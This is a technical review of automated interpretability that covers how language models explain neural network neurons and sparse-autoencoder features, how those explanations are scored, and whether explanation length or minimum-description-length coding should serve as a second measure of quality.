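# Measuring the complexity of natural-language explanations of neural features, and whether shorter explanations serve users better

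## Features, their explanations and how accuracy is scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain what the parts inside a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, looks at inputs that activate a part and writes a sentence describing them. Another, the judge, uses that sentence to predict the part's activity on other inputs, and the explanation's score depends on how close the prediction is to the actual activity. Researchers automate this work because a large network has millions of parts, too many for people to inspect by hand. The usual score measures only accuracy, but some researchers also want to score the length and complexity of explanations.

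### Neurons and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. For every input, each neuron produces one number, its activation, which is higher when the neuron responds more strongly. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of their neurons has one activation per token. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, fires on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, and its machine-written explanation is "days of the week". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where that explanation is wrong. The neuron does not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it does fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

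Many neurons are harder to describe than this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over a combination of neurons.

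If that is right, the combinations make better units to explain than the neurons do, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that takes in a layer's whole list of activations, x, and learns to rewrite it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular mix of neurons), and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present in the input. The directions are the SAE's features and the f values are their activations. Training minimises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. Minimising the total size pushes most features to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the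 feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature barely fires to 98% where it fires strongly. No single neuron in the layer picks out Arabic script in the same way.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and another for transit infrastructure. *DECODE* (2026) reports that more typical SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that the basic difficulty in explaining them is that no feature comes with a correct explanation to check against. Explanations are therefore scored by how well they predict a feature's activations. The same methods work for neurons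 and SAE directions, so "feature" can refer to either.

### How a feature gets its explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the method that later work followed. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, recorded each neuron's activations, and kept the 20 texts that activated the neuron most. They gave these texts and activations to GPT-4, the explainer, which wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the judge, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a new text without access to the real activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

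OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Bricken and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features, using Claude in both roles. They drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning in the texts that activate it most while its other meanings appear at weaker activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, then built the open-source version that made the method routine for SAEs. Their explainer reads passages of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They found that examples from the top of the range tend to produce concise, specific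 explanations that miss the weaker activations, while examples from the whole range can produce explanations too broad to mean much. They also made scoring cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group where the work took place, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

Current methods are variations on this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that samples texts from across the activation range, asks for a description of about 10 to 20 tokens, and checks the description by using it to predict activations. A set-up in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range and asks for one sentence. A different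 model then judges the explanation on up to 50 active and 50 inactive examples from separate articles. A second, harder test takes its inactive examples from places where a similar feature fires. Finished labels look like "references and citations in academic writing", which Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows for a feature of GPT-2 small.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, require that the texts used for scoring not overlap with the texts the explainer saw, since an explanation can fit its own examples and nothing else. However, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked delphi, the current release of EleutherAI's code, and found that the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

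### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The original score is the simulation score. The judge predicts a number p for every token, the feature's real activation there is a, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the two over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A perfect match gives 1 and no linear relation gives 0. Doubling every prediction leaves r where it was, so the judge needs the pattern right and not the scale.

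Predicting a number for each token is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues argue that because an SAE feature is off most of the time, the main thing to predict is whether it is on. For two of their scores, the judge therefore answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge says whether those tokens activate it. Their example is a feature whose explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. In detection, the judge should say yes to a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to a passage about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the judge should say yes to the Gronkowski passage with "tight end" marked, but no to a passage about offensive line coaches with only the word "about" marked, although its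 subject is football.

Balanced accuracy is a common way to combine the judge's answers into a score. It averages the share of active examples that the judge accepts and the share of inactive examples that it rejects. A judge that accepts every example scores 0.5.

The scores agree only in part. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings over 600 scores and found a correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. Detection is more lenient because the judge does not have to find the right token in the passage.

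A high score can also depend less on the explanation than it seems to. Chen examined 500 features of GPT-2 small for which Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results. Most of the active examples are 17-token snippets with the strongest activation in the exact middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models acting as judges. (Neuronpedia does not keep the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code; a rule that only counts marks, and depends less on that reconstruction, reached 0.969.) The finding casts doubt on how high such scores are more than on how they rank features. In a test with one judge and 49 features, Chen could not show that the flaw changes the ranking. Comparing the scores for a feature's real explanation and one from another feature is a better guide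 than the real explanation's score alone. On cleaner data, with passages cut at random points, the same judge's simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with another feature's, which shows that it did use the explanations there.

### Precision, recall and the pets example

A yes-or-no prediction can fail in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Call the inputs that activate the feature A, and the inputs that fit the explanation C. Three scores compare them:

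- Recall is the share of A that also lies in C: of the inputs that activate the feature, how many fit the explanation?
- Precision is the share of C that also lies in A: of the inputs that fit the explanation, how many activate the feature?
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both A and C, divided by the number in at least one of them.

Huang and colleagues used the first two to audit OpenAI's explanations. They took 300 neurons whose explanations were among OpenAI's best-scoring, with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fit each explanation, and searched a large body of text for passages that activate each neuron. Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the inputs that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit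 the explanation.

Oikarinen and colleagues have a small example that shows what each score rewards. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on pets, which means on the first three. Four candidate explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Images it covers | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
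| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron activates on every image of a pet and on no others. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision, because every image of a dog activates it. Recall alone cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet", and precision alone cannot distinguish between "dog", "cat" and "pet". Of the three scores, only intersection over union (IoU) is perfect for "pet" and lower for every other label. Oikarinen and colleagues went on to test 18 scores by randomly deleting half of a correct explanation's matches, or doubling them, and checking whether the score fell. IoU and plain correlation were among the five that passed. Several popular scores failed, including some that favour broad labels.

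The error in "animal" comes from its breadth, meaning how many inputs the explanation covers, not its length. "Animal" and "pet" are one word each, but "animal" covers twice as many of the images. "Dog or cat" is three words long and covers the same three images as "pet".

People easily confuse an explanation's length with its narrowness, because adding words often narrows a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt", and correcting that label takes more words. But a narrower label can also be shorter. *SAEExplainer* (2026) looks at a feature specific to the programming language Dart, which Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, and "Dart code" would be both narrower and shorter. Extra words can also widen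 an explanation. EleutherAI's blog post describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad. Adding "after don't" makes it too narrow, and adding "or won't" widens it to the correct label, which is the longest of the three.

A feature's complexity is a property of the network, so rewording the explanation doesn't change it. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text responds to all four whether its label is "citations" or a full paragraph. OpenAI noted in its 2023 post that it had asked for short explanations, but some neurons may do things that no short explanation can capture.

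None of the scores contains a term for length, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scoring methods "do not account for explanation length". Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published scores are functions of just two lists, the feature's activations on a set of inputs and the activations predicted from the explanation for the same inputs. The wording therefore affects these scores only through the predictions. On the six images, "pet" and "dog or cat" yield identical predictions, so they tie on every score, and a forty-word explanation would tie with them if it led the judge to the same predictions. Developers instead limit length while the explainer is writing. Paulo and colleagues prompt it for explanations that are "short and concise", and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cuts it off at 120 tokens.

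## Why length is proposed as a second measure of quality

Because the usual scores ignore length, a table listing every possible input and the neuron's activation on it would get a perfect correlation of 1, since a judge could look up each activation. But the table only repeats the data that the explainer started from, and someone who reads it still doesn't know what the neuron responds to. A good explanation must therefore meet a second standard besides accuracy, and the table's enormous length suggests that this standard might be brevity.

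### The straightforward explanation and the virtue of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar argument about whole networks in *Evaluating Explanations*. They use the term "straightforward explanation" for a record of every calculation a network performs on a given input. This record is completely accurate and amounts to a formal proof that the network produces its output from that input. It also traces cause and effect step by step, and anyone can check it. But it treats each input separately, makes no new predictions, and compresses nothing, since it is as complex as the network's own weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as a valid explanation but not as a good one, mainly because it isn't simple.

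Their verdict comes from a checklist, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which draws on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. A virtue here is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. The list includes accuracy, consistency, falsifiability (making predictions that could turn out wrong) and unification (connecting separate observations). For choosing between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi put most weight on simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when writing it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the value of

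log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, an extra clause that adds 10 bits of complexity is worth having only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. The formula gives the table of inputs a high first term and a ruinous second one.

Simplicity itself has three definitions in the framework, and lower values are better on each:

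- Parsimony is the number of entities that the explanation posits.
- Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given what the reader already knows.
- Complexity, in the sense of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

These three measures can disagree. A list of the first thousand even numbers has a thousand entries and takes many bits to write out, but a one-line program can generate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider parsimony the weakest of the three, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because a very complex entity counts the same as a very simple one. By this count, "irony" and "the letter e" are equally simple labels for a feature. They say that interpretability researchers have not yet settled on the right measure. Word count is the easiest to use, but it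 is at best a rough approximation of conciseness.

### Limited attention, new inputs and easy refutation

Researchers give several reasons for preferring short explanations, and the reasons don't all support the same measure.

The most familiar reason for measuring length is that readers have limited attention. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews how machine-learning papers define the properties of explanations. It defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, although the formulas in the papers it reviews mostly measure size. How much effort is acceptable depends on the reader. A patient or a loan applicant may have no time for a complicated explanation, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may willingly study a long one, and would rather weed out false leads than miss a real interaction.

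Shorter explanations also don't always take less effort to read. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a small formal language. Its description of a feature that fires on a politician's last name after a title is `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`, which is shorter than the English sentence but easier to read only for someone who has learned the notation. Limited attention is therefore a reason to reduce effort for a particular reader, and only user studies can show whether cutting words does that.

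Another reason is that a compact rule is more likely to hold on new inputs than a list fitted to old ones. Only a table of every possible input would avoid this problem, and nobody could build one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰ passages of 32 tokens. Any real list covers a small sample of these, and its predictions for the rest are guesses.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, tested real lists of this kind on a six-layer language model. For each neuron they took the 20 passages that activate it most, built three predictors from half of them, and tested the predictors on the other half. One predictor was a list of single tokens with the strongest activation seen on each. Another list stored each token together with the five tokens before it. The third predictor was a graph that keeps only the context that matters. To build it, their program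 cuts each passage down to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then blanks out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones the neuron needs, and swaps those for likely substitutes to find other inputs that work. In the results, F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either of them is low:

| Predictor | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | F1, last layer |
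|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with five tokens of context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The list with context is almost always right when it predicts that a neuron will fire, but it misses 87% of the cases in the first layer because the same six tokens rarely recur. The graph does much better, as the argument for compact rules predicts. But the list of single tokens, which has no context, does worse than the graph. Dropping only the context that doesn't matter helped more than making the explanation as short as possible. The comparison also favours the graph because the substitutions gave it extra examples that the lists didn't have.

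The accuracy score in this test was enough to show that the list fails, without any measure of length. When the judge scores an explanation on texts that the explainer never saw, memorised examples don't raise its score. Length adds information mainly when there has been little such testing, because it gives a reason to expect that the shorter of two explanations with the same score will be more accurate on new texts.

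The remaining reason is that an explanation with no unnecessary parts is easier to refute. Huang and colleagues give an example of an unnecessary part that accuracy scoring misses, in which a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method scores the explanation on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, so it can detect the error only if "2001" appears in one of the random five. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, and the explanation almost always gets a perfect score although half of it is wrong. Choosing the shorter of two explanations with the same accuracy score would give the right answer here, "year 2000".

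Preferring the shorter explanation could just as easily lead to a wrong one. "The 2000s" is also shorter than "year 2000 and 2001", but it covers eight more years. Broad or vague concepts are often the hardest to refute, however few words they take. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an example from the physicist David Deutsch. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is eight words long and rules nothing out. Their account of the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis takes 80 words, and each detail can be tested.

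The direct remedy for overly broad explanations is a harder test. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, the test sentences come from the explanation, so about half of those for "year 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001" and make the error obvious. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

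### Features with no short true explanation

A penalty on length assumes that a short true explanation exists. OpenAI conceded that the behaviour of some neurons may be "impossible to describe succinctly" and gave two possible causes. A neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

*NeuronScope* (2026) gives multiple explanations for a neuron that responds to many concepts. One language model drafts broad explanations from the texts that activate the neuron. Others split these into separate parts, group the parts by meaning, and refine an explanation for each group by checking it against real activations. The total text grows with the number of concepts, so a penalty on total length would be largest for the neurons that need the most explaining.

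The problem may also vary by layer. *SAEExplainer* tested explanations at five depths in the language model Gemma-2-9B and found lower scores at intermediate layers, which it attributes to features that are inherently harder to put into words. The scores could also be lower because the explainer is worse at describing those features.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* takes the objection further, arguing that a paragraph is unlikely to capture how an advanced model behaves because the model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but it has little bearing on single features. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, and even at 40 characters each their labels would fill more than a gigabyte, so individual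 labels could be short while the full description remained enormous.

It is still an assumption that features generally have short explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), calls a version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. The paper presents the principle as a conjecture that the field depends on. It also points out that purely random data has no shorter description because it has no regularities, and that compression alone isn't understanding. A zip file, for example, is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

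Where the assumption fails, a length penalty can favour a false explanation over a true one, and it removes rare behaviours first. Take the neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and suppose that HTTP requests make up 5% of the inputs that activate it. A label that lists all four has an IoU of 1. Leaving out "HTTP requests" lowers the IoU to 0.95. If the final score subtracts 0.03 for every word, leaving out those two words also avoids a penalty of 0.06, so the incomplete label scores higher. A reader who trusts it will believe that the neuron ignores HTTP requests.

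A long explanation is also not a reliable sign of a poor feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares groups of features using its own interpretability score. One group averages 0.425 and has explanations of 23.9 words, while another averages 0.862, about twice as high, and has explanations of 22.1 words. This may be partly because explainers write to a fairly fixed length regardless of the feature.

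### Length as a tie-breaker, or as a second number

One reply to these objections is to compare length only between equally accurate explanations. The incomplete label for the four-part neuron would then rank below a complete one because it is less accurate. Boggust and colleagues explained 100 features per layer in three sets of SAEs, using their formal language and two standard methods that produce English. The median length was 41 characters for the formal language, compared with 55 and 139 for the English methods. One English explanation described "54" as a sequence "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the formal version was `[:symbol 54:]`.

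Equal accuracy is hard to establish. Boggust and colleagues describe their explanations as on par with English ones in accuracy, and they ran a statistical test of whether theirs were worse by no more than a small margin. Their explanations passed for all three sets of SAEs on a measure of whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature. On detection they passed only for GPT-2 small, and on another measure of recognising active texts they passed only for one of the two Gemma sets. The shorter explanations may well be equally good, but whether they count as equally accurate depends on the measure and on how large a margin the researcher allows. A wide margin reintroduces a mild length penalty, because a shorter explanation can then be preferred even if it is slightly less accurate.

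Using length as a tie-breaker also requires an accuracy score that length doesn't influence. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model compare two descriptions of a neuron on a passage that activates it. The model is instructed to judge only accuracy and not to prefer a description because it is longer or more detailed. But under the same instructions, a description should win if at least one of its themes fits the passage, and extra themes shouldn't count against it. This is fair to neurons with several meanings, but it means that adding themes can help a description and never hurt it, so one that listed every possible theme would never lose on this test. The lookup table has the same advantage on a larger scale. Tests on passages that don't activate the neuron would expose the excess themes, and reporting length next to the result would at least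 show how long the description is.

The other reply is to report accuracy and length as two separate numbers and let the reader choose. For the four-part neuron, one label would have an IoU of 1 at nine words and the other 0.95 at seven. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing explanations this way, along a Pareto frontier, which is the set of explanations that nobody can make simpler without losing accuracy or more accurate without adding complexity. They point to a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation gives a bound close to the real accuracy with little computation. Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound but takes the most computation, so the lookup table is at one end of the frontier instead of at the top of a ranking. Nobody has yet made the method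 work on much larger models.

Reporting accuracy and length separately avoids setting one trade-off between them for every reader. A patient and a protein scientist can choose different balances of the two. But separate scores don't produce a single ranking, which developers need when they train an explainer automatically, so at that stage they still have to use a length penalty or a cut-off.

### Random baselines and the limits of both measures

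Accuracy has another weakness that length cannot fix. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares normal SAEs with versions in which one main part stays at or near random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values, a second lets them move only slightly from their random starting points during training, and a third fixes the encoder at random values instead. If interpretability scores show whether training has found meaningful features, normal SAEs should easily beat all three.

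Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 strongly activating passages, then used the description to classify 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Normal SAEs averaged 0.90, and the baseline with nearly random directions averaged 0.87. Normal SAEs and the baseline also scored close to each other when single features were used to identify topics and other concepts (0.72 against 0.69) and when feature activations were changed to edit facts inside the model (0.72 against 0.73).

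This baseline is only partly random. The rule for staying close allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the encoder trains freely, so the SAE still learns a good deal. The baseline with a random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The interpretability scores also come from a single training run. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard SAE test suite and found that several measures vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, so small gaps on such tests are hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

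Even so, the result weakens the common inference that a feature with an accurate description is one of the units the network itself computes with. A high accuracy score shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active. The companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi makes the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

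Measuring length would not expose the nearly random features, because their explanations are as short as those of normal SAE features. Labels from the baselines include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", and these may accurately describe when the features fire. Length can help to choose between two explanations of the same feature, but here the doubt is whether the feature itself is meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues suggest running the same baselines alongside any new SAE, and counting a high score as evidence of meaningful features only when it clearly exceeds the baselines' scores.

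## Measuring length in words and in bits

The easiest way to measure an explanation's length is to count its characters, words or tokens. These counts are quick to compute and anyone can repeat them, but they don't reflect what the words mean. Measuring length in bits takes more work, but length and inaccuracy can then be added together. The result depends on choices that a word count doesn't require.

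### Characters, words and tokens

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method that puts an SAE feature's direction into words directly, gives some features shorter labels than Neuronpedia does. For a feature that fires on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" (four words), and the new label is "forever" (one word). For a feature that fires on words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci", Neuronpedia's label is "Gu followed by letters or syllables" (six words), and the new label is "gu- prefix" (two words). The label "forever" names a narrower concept than the one it replaces, while the two "gu" labels mean nearly the same thing. A reader can't tell from the word counts that the first difference comes from the concept and the second from the phrasing.

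Short labels can also be hard to understand. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of a small language model as active on some "copula verbs". A linguist needs only those two words, but most other readers would do better with a fifteen-word explanation, "words like 'is', 'was' and 'seems', which link a subject to a description of it".

Other short labels are easy to read but mislead. Boggust and colleagues' formal language describes one feature as `[:field musician:]`, although the feature fires on names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". The label wrongly implies that "guitarist" would also activate the feature strongly. They suggest that a richer version of the language could use `[:field musician.name:]`, which is five characters longer.

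Character counts are especially hard to compare across notations. `[:symbol 54:]` has 13 characters, and only two of them identify what the feature fires on. A practised reader skips the rest, so the median of 41 characters for this language probably overstates how much there is to read. Token counts are higher for some technical terms, because a rare word often splits into several tokens. But each language model splits text in its own way, so the same label can have two different lengths.

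A word limit doesn't fix the length of an explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a test on 2,240 features in which the explainer had a limit of 15, 30 or 60 words and a token cap that rose with the word limit. Its explanations averaged 23.0, 29.3 and 35.5 words respectively. Quadrupling the limit made them only about 50% longer, and the judge's accuracy at ranking examples by activation rose from 57.3% to 60.2%. Studies of the effect of length therefore need to measure the explanations themselves rather than rely on the limit in the prompt.

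Researchers who work on a different kind of explanation already have a measure of complexity that isn't a count. An attribution gives each input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income or age, a score for how much it contributed to one output. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn these scores into shares of the total and take the entropy of the shares:

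complexity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, where Pᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Here gᵢ is the score of input i. Complexity is 0 if one input has the whole share, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten inputs have equal shares. The formula requires a fixed list of inputs with a number for each, and an explanation such as "days of the week" has no such numbers. Giving every word an equal share would not help, because the entropy would then be the logarithm of the word count.

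### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle (MDL), from statistics, measures length and accuracy in the same unit. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data with fewer symbols. One of his examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to reach the ground. A sender can shorten the message by transmitting the formula for falling objects, the heights, and the small differences between the predicted and measured times, instead of transmitting every time in full.

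This is a two-part code, and its total length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D for someone who already has H. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total. For a feature, H is the explanation and D is the record of which tokens activate the feature. The better the explanation predicts that record, the fewer bits remain to be sent. An event to which the explanation gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a firing that was 50% likely costs 1 bit and one that was 1% likely costs 6.6.

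An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. In any group of n tokens where a share q are active, the record costs about n × H(q) bits, with

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Without any explanation, q is 0.01 for the whole text and the record costs about 808 bits. Now suppose that a short label costs 30 bits and picks out 200 tokens, 90 of which really activate the feature. The receiver still has to learn which 90 of those 200 are active, and which 10 of the other 9,800. That takes about 312 bits. A longer explanation costs 300 bits and picks out 110 tokens, 98 of them correctly, which leaves about 82 bits. The short label wins, with a total of 342 bits against 382. (These sums leave out the small cost of telling the receiver how often each group of tokens is active.)

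The result changes with the amount of text. If the feature and both explanations behave the same way on shorter and longer texts, the totals are:

| Explanation | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 bits | 808 bits | 8,079 bits |
| Short label (30 bits) | 61 bits | 342 bits | 3,153 bits |
| Long explanation (300 bits) | 308 bits | 382 bits | 1,121 bits |

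The sender transmits the explanation once, but has to correct its errors on every stretch of text. The long explanation takes 270 more bits to send and saves about 230 bits of corrections per 10,000 tokens, so it makes the total message shorter for any text longer than roughly 11,700 tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the total is longer than it would be with no explanation.

The short label has an IoU of 90/210, or 0.43, and the long explanation has 98/112, or 0.88, whatever the amount of text. By accuracy alone, the long explanation is far better. But it gives a shorter two-part code only when there is enough text for its accuracy to save more bits than its extra words add.

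The number of tokens therefore determines how much accuracy counts relative to length, and researchers have to choose it. Language models train on far more than 11,700 tokens. On a text as long as their training data, a difference of 270 bits is trivial, since the longer explanation makes it up by predicting about 27 firings that the label misses, at 10 bits each. Almost any extra clause that made predictions slightly better would then reduce the total. But an explanation doesn't become easier to read when the text it describes gets longer. The explanation with the smallest total is best for transmitting a record of activations, but it would take separate evidence to show that it is also best for understanding the feature.

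### Description length for SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought MDL to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend who must be able to rebuild them to within some error ε. The sender transmits the SAE's feature activations for each token, along with the decoder that turns them back into the layer's activations. The description length (DL) is the total:

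DL = bits for the feature activations + bits for the decoder

Among the SAEs whose error is below ε, the one with the smallest DL is the MDL-SAE.

Compression alone could produce a code that nobody can interpret, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition that they call independent additivity. An explanation e of several active features together must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one:

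e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A reader who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" also understands "the big blue bouncy ball". If SAE features combine in the same way, a reader can understand each one separately. Otherwise, the reader would also have to learn how features interact, and an SAE with 25,000 features has more than 312 million pairs. An ordinary SAE decoder meets this condition because it adds up the features' directions. The condition also makes the bits easy to count, because the length of the whole code is the sum of the lengths for the separate features.

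The usual measure of an SAE's simplicity is sparsity, the average number of features active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify sparsity as a form of parsimony, since it counts entities, and description length as a form of conciseness. The two can favour different SAEs. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each activation takes B bits, the code for one token needs at most about

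L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to say which features are active. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but identifying each one then takes more bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of encoding GPT-2's activations. A published SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on an average token, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per activation. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly needs 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The formula adds 1,999 bits for identifying the feature to 7 bits for its activation, while 13,993 is the product of the two numbers. With the formula's figure, the SAE still has the shortest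 code, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also somewhat favours the SAE, because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature activations to about 5 bits each, and calculated each SAE's description length. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and their descriptions were long because they included so many activations. Very wide SAEs with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the training images, and their descriptions were long because identifying each active feature took so many bits. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes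 that several digits could share.

The result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit. But the claim that the stroke features are more interpretable rests on looking at samples of them. Nobody measured whether people understood them better, and handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

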